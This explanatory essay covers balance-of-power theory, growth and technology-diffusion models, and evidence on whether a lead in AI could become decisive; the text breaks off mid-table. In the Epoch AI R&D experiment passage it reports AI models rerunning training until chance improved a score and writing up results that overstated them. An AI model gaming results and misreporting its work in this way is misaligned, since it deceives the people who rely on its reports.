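# Can a balance of power hold when one actor grows faster than the rest? Theory, history and AI

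## What do classical balance-of-power results prove, and what do they assume about resources?

The balance of power is an idea from international relations about how states stay independent when no government stands above them. In its usual form, states that fear domination join forces against any state that is becoming too strong, and their combined strength keeps it from conquering the rest. Since the 1980s, political scientists have restated the idea in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. The reasoning applies to any rivals that could absorb or subdue one another. It would apply to countries or companies competing over AI if AI came to do much of the research that improves AI and being ahead began to help the leader get further ahead.

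Most of this theory concerns how strong each actor is now. But an actor too weak to threaten anyone today can still be on course to outweigh everyone, so a balance of power that exists on current figures can disappear on projected ones. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989), whose book *The Balance of Power* contains a full version of the theory, open their chapter *Preventive war* with Thucydides on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. They accept his view that conflict comes as much from differences in growth rates as from relative power at any one moment.

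An actor's stock is the resources it holds at a given moment. Its share is its stock divided by the total of all actors' stocks, and its growth rate is the percentage by which its stock rises in a year. A coalition is any group of actors that pool their resources, and a single actor also counts as one. An actor is predominant if it holds more than half of all resources and so can defeat all the others together. For example, if five actors hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, the total is 300. The largest has a 40 percent share, and no actor is predominant because that would take more than 150 units.

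### Threats and counterthreats

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published the basic model in 1986. It is static, describing what the actors could do to each other under a single distribution of resource stocks. The book's second chapter, *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, gives its only explicit rule: any player can overcome a weaker one. Since coalitions pool their resources, a coalition with more than half of the total can take everything from the actors outside it. Niou and Ordeshook call such a coalition winning and any other coalition, including one with exactly half, losing.

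Each actor wants more resources but puts survival first. The model's most important assumption is that each actor also looks ahead. Suppose two actors plan to destroy a third, and dividing the spoils would give one of them more than half of all resources. The other will refuse, because its partner could then take everything it has, including its share of the spoils. So even actors that want more resources will attack only if they can divide the spoils in a way that leaves no attacker at the mercy of another.

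In this model, a threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to move to a new distribution in which its members gain and somebody else loses. Suppose five actors have 60 units each. Three of them could threaten to seize everything from the other two and hold 100 each. A counterthreat is a rival proposal by a target of the threat that wins over some of the attackers. One of the two targets could keep its own 60 and offer two of the attackers 120 each, taking the extra units from the remaining pair. These three start with 180 of the 300 units, a majority, and both attackers prefer 120 to 100.

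The attacker now left out will then look for an offer of its own. A counterthreat is viable if the actor that makes it still survives after the others have had a chance to respond. An actor with a viable counterthreat against every threat is safe, even if nobody is loyal to it or values the balance of power for its own sake.

### The two theorems

Niou and Ordeshook distinguish system stability from resource stability. A distribution of resources is system stable if no coalition can eliminate any actor from it, and resource stable if no coalition can change it to its own advantage. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, describes a resource-stable system as frozen. Such a system must also be system stable, because an actor that can't lose any resources can't be eliminated. But a system-stable system need not be resource stable, since actors may gain and lose territory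 for centuries without any of them disappearing.

An actor is essential if adding it to at least one losing coalition makes that coalition a winning one. The theorem on survival states that a system is system stable if and only if every actor in it is essential.

Intuitively, if a threatened actor is essential, some group of actors needs it to reach a majority, so that group has a reason to accept its offer. If it is inessential, every coalition that would win with it would also win without it. Its potential partners can drop it and divide its resources among themselves, so no offer it makes can save it.

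An actor's size is a poor guide to whether it is essential. With three actors, each is essential, however small it is, as long as none holds more than half of the resources. If they hold 149, 149 and 2, the actor with 2 can still decide which of the other two wins. But with four actors, a small one may not be essential. If they hold 100, 100, 90 and 10, any two of the three larger actors already have a majority, and adding 10 to any one of them does not give it a majority.

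The theorem on resources is much more restrictive. A system is resource stable only if one actor holds exactly half of the total. If one actor has 150 of 300, the others together also have 150 and cannot beat it. Any winning coalition must therefore include the large actor, which will join only if it gains. But any gain would make it predominant, and its partners would be its next targets. Actors who look ahead will not help it, so no winning coalition forms and the distribution of resources stays the same.

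The first example shows how actors can reach that point. The actors start with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, and the three largest threaten to destroy one of the actors with 40 and to hold 140, 60 and 60 afterwards. The target can survive by ceding 30 units, three quarters of its stock, to the largest actor. The largest then has 150, more than the 140 it expected from the attack, and the distribution becomes 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10.

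| Stocks (total 300) | Is every actor essential? | System stable | Resource stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 150, 50, 50, 40, 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100, 100, 90, 10 | No, the actor with 10 never tips a coalition | No | No |
| 160, 50, 50, 40 | No, the actor with 160 wins alone | No | No |

Niou and Ordeshook's theorems fit neither side of an older argument about stability. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) describes a balance-of-power school, which holds that an even distribution of power is more stable, and a preponderance school, which holds that a very uneven one is. Statistical studies have supported both sides. But that argument is about the probability of war, whereas the theorems are about which actors can be sure of surviving and which can be sure of keeping their resources. An equal split among five actors guarantees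 that they all survive, but not that they all keep their resources. The distribution that guarantees resources is uneven, with one actor holding exactly half the total.

### How far the results depend on the rules of the game

Escaping by ceding resources looks fragile. In the example, the other attackers could raise their own offer and promise the largest actor 150 as well. Whether the target survives may then depend on who moves first.

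Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, analyzes the same problem as a non-cooperative game, in which no outside authority enforces agreements and the order of moves is explicit. Two attackers face a victim, which directs its resistance at one of them. The other can then absorb the victim's resources, and its ally has to worry that it will gain more than half of all resources. If it tries to, the ally and the victim both prefer to turn on it together. Wagner concludes that victims stay independent partly because attackers cannot stop each other from exploiting the division of the spoils. He suggests that the US-Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany may be an example.

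Wagner discusses the escape by transfer. If the victim can hand the unopposed attacker just enough to reach half, it prefers to do so because it loses less than it would by fighting. But the result changes if the other attacker has time to make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete. In Wagner's version, how much the victim keeps depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources compared with how long the others need to redirect theirs. He calls this form of the conclusion somewhat artificial, but it introduces speed into a theory that otherwise deals only in amounts.

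Wagner's other results mostly support the claim that a balance can hold. He finds that constant-sum systems, where one actor's gain is always another's loss, can be stable with two to five actors, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. The more stable of his peaceful distributions are unequal, as in Niou and Ordeshook's theorem. He also finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. The victim survives because its attackers cannot trust each other, and binding agreements could remove that protection.

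*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003) models a world in which wealth is the only source of power and any coalition with more than half of it can take everything. Jordan looks for a stable set, which is a group of distributions in which none would displace another and every distribution outside the group loses to one inside it. The set again includes the distributions in which one player has half the wealth, but it also includes equal splits among two, four, eight or any other power of two. For example, if four players have 75 each, three of them could rob the fourth and hold 100 each, but then two of those three could rob the third and hold 150 each. Each of the three can see that it might be the next victim, so the first robbery doesn't happen. Under Niou and Ordeshook's definitions, all four players would survive in this split, but their shares could still change. A distribution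 in which one player has exactly half is therefore stable in both models, but whether other distributions are also stable depends on the definition of stability.

Models with other rules give bleaker results. In *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* (2017), each country divides its power among its adversaries, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no country can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If all the countries are adversaries and each is weaker than the others combined, the same distribution of power can support different equilibria. In one, the rivals balance one another. In another, only one country survives, because the rest have exhausted their power against each other. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) uses the same type of model, and its results again depend on whether one country is stronger than all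 the others combined. If one is, it is the only secure country. If none is, there may be an equilibrium in which every country is precarious, with support that only just matches the force against it.

All these models treat an actor with more than half of the resources as a special danger. They disagree about how safe actors are when none has that much, and the conclusion that they are safe depends on actors being able to bargain and look several moves ahead. Niou and Ordeshook (1990) rebuilt their theory as a non-cooperative game in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*. They concluded only that "there exists at least one world" in which a balance of power ensures sovereignty, and they compared that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

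### What the static model takes for granted

The classical results depend heavily on the assumption that the larger side always wins, so a smaller defender can neither deter an attack by threatening heavy losses nor survive one by luck. They also assume that every actor knows what resources every other actor holds, and so can tell when a partner is about to reach half of the total. An actor that misjudged this could help create the predominant power it most fears.

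The model also assumes that resources can pass from loser to winner, or from a threatened actor to its protector, without loss. Land and computer chips roughly fit this assumption. Know-how does not, because an actor that shares a method for training an AI system still has the method afterwards. A threatened company could therefore exchange its knowledge for protection and still keep that knowledge, which the model does not allow for.

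Finally, total resources are constant. Actors can change the distribution only by taking resources or giving them away, so every change is subject to threats and counterthreats. This assumption is in question when one actor grows faster than the rest. It was a deliberate simplification, which Ordeshook and colleagues go on to relax in a two-period model with growth. Their definition of resource stability already makes an exception for uneven growth, since under it the distribution "can change only due to differences in the vitality of economies." The political theorist Arthur Burns had made a similar reservation in 1968, in a passage they quote, writing that the power-political process tends towards a stable equilibrium that only "autonomous changes" can upset. Growth is such a change, because an actor can grow past half of the total without attacking anyone or needing a partner's agreement.

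Whether an actor is essential, and whether one actor holds half, depend only on shares of the total. If every actor's resources grew by 10 percent a year, the shares would stay the same, and each year's distribution would pass or fail the same tests as the last. Unequal growth changes the shares, and the distribution that looked most secure is the first to fail. If the actor with 150 of 300 units grows by 1 percent while the others do not grow, it has 151.5 units against their combined 150 and becomes predominant.

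The tests also give little warning that one actor is about to outgrow all the others combined. In the earlier example of five actors with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, suppose one of the two smallest doubles its stock every year while the rest stay the same. It has 80 of 340 units after one year and 160 of 420 after two, when it is the largest actor. In both years every actor is still essential, so by the theorem the system is still system stable. After three years the growing actor has 320 units, more than the other four's combined 260.

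## When does faster growth widen a lead, and when do followers catch up?

How soon a fast-growing actor becomes predominant depends on its starting share and on the growth-rate gap, which is its own growth rate g minus the growth rate h of all the others combined. Suppose it starts with a share s of all resources. In t years its stock grows by a factor of e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. The others' combined stock starts at 1 − s and grows by a factor of e^(ht). The two stocks are equal when

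t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g − h)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment and not once a year.

If an actor has a 20 percent share, the others together have four times its stock. If it grows at 10 percent a year and they grow at 3 percent, it reaches half of the total in (ln 4)/0.07, or about 20 years. If it grows at 100 percent a year instead, it takes about 1.4 years.

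| Starting share | Years to reach half at 5% against 3% | At 10% against 3% | At 100% against 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 66 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 147 | 42 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 69 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 20 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

A faster-growing actor's small starting share protects the others less than one might expect. An actor that starts with 1 percent of all resources takes only about 3.3 times as long to reach half as one that starts with 20 percent. Doubling the growth-rate gap always halves the time.

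The formula assumes that the gap stays constant, which is a strong assumption over 66 years and a weaker one over 17 months. The gap could widen if growth feeds on itself, or close if the others copy the leader.

### Growth that speeds up

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. If all actors grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them never change.

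Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so that doubling times shorten. One simple version is the hyperbolic equation

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is always k times its current size. A larger economy therefore grows faster than a smaller one even if both follow the same equation with the same k. The table shows two economies that start at sizes 1 and 0.5, with k = 0.02.

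| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0% and 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 3.3% and 1.3% |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10% and 1.7% |
| 49 | 50.0 | 0.98 | 51 | 100% and 2.0% |

In year 50 the larger economy's output would be infinite. That can't happen, so the equation can at best describe growth until some limit stops the acceleration. Most of the lead develops in the last few years before then, and its final size depends heavily on when the limit applies.

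The main historical evidence for acceleration is the growth of world output over the last 10,000 years. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. He attributes this to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year. If AI systems could replace both workers and researchers, an economy could turn extra output into extra AI systems, which would produce more ideas, as extra people once did. Davidson concludes that growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible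 but far from certain.

Most economists expect much slower growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the economists forecast US growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. To explain why their overall forecasts stay close to past trends, they cited slow adoption, an aging population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. The study also found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve.

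It is possible to doubt that AI will soon cause explosive economic growth without doubting the technology. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that data center construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised US output by about 0.6 percent by increasing demand. He thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs debatable and not large.

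If these economists are right, the slow column of the first table applies to national economies. A country that started with a fifth of world output and grew at 5 percent a year while the rest grew at 3 percent would need about 69 years to reach half. But Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and explicitly leave the distant future open. Total output may also be the wrong measure of power if a country's AI systems or weapons improve much faster than its economy grows.

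### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a follower makes every advance that the leader makes, but a year later. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with a fixed lag of this kind in modeling how new techniques spread. The follower is now where the leader was a year ago, so the leader is ahead by whatever it gained in the past year. That lead is 3 percent if the leader grows 3 percent a year, a factor of 2 if it doubles every year, and a factor of 4,096 (twelve doublings) if it doubles every month.

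The size of the leader's advantage depends on how many times the leader doubles during the follower's delay. A follower one month behind a leader that doubles every month is only a factor of 2 behind, the same as a follower one year behind a leader that doubles every year.

When the growth rate is constant, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader also stays at the same ratio to it. If growth accelerates, the ratio widens even though the delay has not changed. For example, if a follower retraces the path of the larger economy in the table above one year late, the leader is 2 percent ahead in year 0, 10 percent ahead in year 40 and twice as large in year 49. If growth slows, the ratio narrows. Once the leader reaches a ceiling and stops growing, the follower reaches the same ceiling a year later and the lead disappears.

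### How copying limits a lead

Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable to assume a fixed lag, because people have more reason to adopt new techniques when the gain from doing so is larger. Their second model replaces the lag with a catch-up rate. They had in mind the gap between the best techniques available and the techniques in use, but economists have since applied the model to leading and following countries. In that version,

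follower's growth rate = c × (leader's level / follower's level − 1)

where c measures the speed of copying. The further behind the follower is, the faster it grows. If the leader grows at rate g, the gap changes until the follower's growth rate is also g, and from then on the ratio of follower to leader stays at c/(c + g).

When the copying speed is c = 0.1 and the leader grows at 2 percent a year, the follower settles at 0.83 of the leader's level. If the leader grows at 100 percent a year with the same copying speed, the follower settles at 0.09 of the leader's level, even though it too then grows at 100 percent a year.

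Diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft, thus limits how large the lead can get in this model. Whether the leader is predominant within that limit depends on how many followers there are. If it has ten followers that differ from it only in technology, and output is proportional to technology, the leader produces about 11 percent of total output when it grows at 2 percent and about 52 percent when it grows at 100 percent.

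The reassuring conclusion that followers always end up growing as fast as the leader depends on a detail of the equation, as Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) show in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*. In the variant they call logistic, a large gap makes copying harder, perhaps because the most advanced technology doesn't suit a country that is far behind. A follower then keeps up only if its copying speed plus its own rate of innovation exceeds the leader's growth rate. Otherwise the ratio of follower to leader falls towards zero.

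The two versions give similar results at low growth rates. If the leader grows at 2 percent and the follower copies at a speed of 0.1 without innovating itself, the follower settles at 0.80 of the leader's level in the logistic version and 0.83 in the original. But if the leader grows at more than 10 percent, this follower falls further and further behind in the logistic version.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on productivity data from 84 countries for 1960 to 1995, and the logistic version fitted better. In their model, schooling determines how well a country can copy. They estimated that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of these fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only four countries still had too little. This suggests that a follower can be too far behind to copy, but the evidence comes from a period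 when the leading economy grew slowly, and no data exist on how well countries copy from a leader that doubles every year.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson later applied these ideas to competition between countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought. In the essay, which he presents as speculative, he asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He sets aside the possibility that others would use force to stop it.

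He begins with countries that neither trade with nor copy each other. If each follows the hyperbolic equation, the largest grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output. For this to happen, output must come to double every couple of years. He thinks physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade extensively grow like one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the others could form a trading bloc three times its size and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Niou and Ordeshook's predominant actor has to pass the same threshold, but for a different reason: passing it lets the actor defeat all the others.

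The five actors from the earlier example, with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, show how much the trading bloc matters. Suppose each follows the hyperbolic equation, with k set so that the largest initially grows at 4 percent a year. If all five grow separately, the largest overtakes the other four combined after about 11 years. If the four smaller actors instead trade as a single economy of 180 units, they initially grow at 6 percent a year, and the largest actor's share falls from 40 to 29 percent over the same 11 years.

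Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (The US share is now 25 percent, so it can't rise eightfold, but if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 200/275, or 73 percent.) China might pass half if it led instead. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

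**Supply chains.** No country makes everything it needs. The steps in making semiconductors, for example, are spread across many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate the ones it lacked. In Forethought's example, a break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output still has more than half, and goes on to outgrow the rest. An economy that doubles every year recovers from the loss in about 19 months, whereas one that grows at 3 percent needs 37 years. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it gets terms that preserve its advantage.

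This reply works only if the break hurts everyone about equally. Suppose the leader has 55 percent of world output and depends more on others than they depend on it. If its output falls to a quarter of its previous level while theirs falls to a third, its share drops below half and they outgrow it.

**Diffusion.** Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can buy, study and copy them. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made similar systems easier for others to build. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

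Those sales would be very profitable, because AI that does cognitive work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build advanced robots. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German firms might also keep most of the profit.

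Some critics think this overstates how much copying would help. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and reproduce it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets might also become easier to keep, because once AI systems do the research, few people would know anything worth leaking and spies would have no researchers to recruit. But AI could also speed up copying. Someone copying a product starts with a working example, or at least knows that it can work, so it is not obvious why AI should help them less than it helps the inventor.

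Nelson and Phelps's ratio can put numbers on this disagreement, because it depends only on copying speed relative to growth. With a copying speed of 0.1 and a leader growing at 3 percent, the follower settles at 0.77 of the leader's level. If the leader's growth becomes a hundred times faster but copying doesn't speed up, the follower settles at 0.03. The ratio returns to 0.77 if copying also becomes a hundred times faster, but only reaches 0.25 if copying becomes ten times faster. So the outcome depends on how good the followers' own AI is, or how freely the leader's companies sell them AI.

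Followers could have another chance later if AI software stopped improving rapidly while factories still had years of fast growth ahead. They could then obtain AI about as good as the leader's and catch up in industry. The critics expect rapid software progress and fast industrial growth to overlap, so they think the leader would already have more than half of the useful physical capital by the time followers had comparable AI.

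**Precedent.** Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with each other, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc, just as the four equal players in Jordan's model refrain from robbing one another.

Davidson gives several reasons why this restraint might fail. Members may accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology may hold the bloc together and leave a smaller group with no similar cause to unite around. AI might let members make binding promises never to split, which would support Wagner's suggestion that binding agreements can make a system less stable. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent one part from breaking away. Davidson finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most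 persuasive.

**Resources in space.** A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources in space that nobody yet controls. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources, claiming them would make it dominant. Davidson leaves open whether the race would be that lopsided.

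Even if every country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output only because it has better technology. When technology reaches its limits, the others catch up and that share falls. But if the country has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it keeps them after losing its technological lead.

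Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He considers this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI reached human level, but later wrote that faster doubling seemed more plausible than he had thought.

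He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely to do so are the United States and its allies, acting together and extending existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

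### A model with several feedbacks

The Forethought essay presents feedback and copying as separate arguments. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research institute RAND, combines them in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedbacks keep widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

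Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, in deployment (how widely each uses AI in its economy) and in the hardware available to run AI. If investment responds slowly, there is also a separate gap in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means equality. Sytsma gives the leader a temporary head start, then examines whether its lead fades or grows.

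When hardware is plentiful, two equations decide this:

change in technology gap = −p × technology gap + a × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = b × technology gap − q × deployment gap

Here p and q are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, mainly through copying. The strength of learning from use, a, is how strongly the data and experience from wider deployment improve the technology, and b is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The lead grows if a × b is greater than p × q, and otherwise it fades.

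Two of Sytsma's examples show the difference. In one, progress has hit a "scaling wall." The copying rates p and q are both 0.25, and the feedbacks a and b are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the feedbacks is 0.005, far below the product of the copying rates, 0.0625, so the lead disappears. In the other, a "development flywheel," copying is almost as fast, with p and q both 0.2, but a and b are both 0.9. The product of the feedbacks is 0.81, far above the 0.04 for copying, so the lead grows even though each gap would close on its own.

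The number p can also be negative. Better AI then speeds up the leader's research so much that the technology gap widens by itself, which is often called an intelligence explosion. The product p × q is then negative, so the lead always grows.

Scarce hardware limits how fast the leader can deploy AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up, because the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware. If m is the strength of this reinvestment and r is the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close, the lead grows when a × m is greater than p × (r − m), provided that other investment adjusts quickly. With the flywheel's values, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the shortage protects the leader. Slow investment in other capital mostly delays the divergence, and it can't prevent the divergence when hardware is plentiful.

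Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He recorded how often the feedbacks would close the gap and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from equality, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years.

| Head start | Gap closes: fast / slow investment | Income gap reaches 100-fold: fast / slow investment |
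|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed. Overall, the feedbacks closed the gap in about 21 percent of runs, and the income gap reached 100-fold in about 51 percent. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher.

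These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He let the technology gap do anything from shrink at a rate of 0.30 to grow by itself at a rate of 0.50. The gap is self-reinforcing in five eighths of that range, so about five eighths of the runs would diverge even without any other feedback. He based the upper end on estimates of how much automated AI research could speed up software progress, and on his own assumption that a quarter of the speed-up would become a lasting lead. He acknowledges that the upper end has no historical precedent.

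Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove 2. Roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 runs had no self-reinforcing technology. Only about 5 percent of these produced a hundredfold gap, and more than half converged. In the model, a lead can therefore become decisive without an intelligence explosion, but within these ranges it rarely becomes extreme in 20 years.

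Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The more effective of two policy packages restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to turn income into hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology (only about 80 cases), but in just 6.2 percent of the cases with it. The strongest version, applied early, could prevent the gap in about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing technology. The simulation assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions.

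The model has only two blocs, so it can't be used to test whether several followers could keep up by pooling their technology and hardware. It also gives copying less force at large gaps than Nelson and Phelps's equation does. In their equation, the follower's growth rate rises in direct proportion to the leader's relative advantage, so the ratio of leader to follower always settles. In Sytsma's model, the boost from copying rises only with the logarithm of that ratio, no faster than the feedbacks that widen it, so nothing stops a gap that has started to diverge. He notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would diverge, and those that did could still level off at a very large size.

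## Do current data show AI leads widening?

Fast progress in AI disturbs a balance of power only when one developer or country keeps growing faster than the others, because otherwise their shares stay the same. Checking for this requires measuring how much AI now speeds up AI research and how much of that speed-up the followers share.

Good evidence shows that AI progress has sped up, but the evidence that the lead is widening is much weaker. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with no steady trend. Most of the measurements end too early to capture the latest acceleration.

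### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks.

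The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A leader's tenfold advantage in time horizon therefore can't simply be read as ten times the capability.

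Time horizons also favor tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgment, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

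Two experiments test research ability more directly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran them so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

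This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores still double only every 14.6 months, with no such break. Choosing experiments better multiplies the computing power a developer already has, so two developers with the same model gain in proportion to their computing power.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which the models did poorly. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human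 method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still did not fully match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the original paper. This suggests that reading about a method is not enough for an AI system to reproduce its benefits, which matters for followers as well as leaders. But this is only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

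The most direct evidence about a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

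A doubling of pace does not show that growth will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a shortage could still slow progress later. He concludes that the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely but that it "still could go either way." Without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

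### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Every model that led the index between 2023 and December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

| US model | Released | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Months taken |
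|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) or an earlier model | 7 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.0 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 4 |
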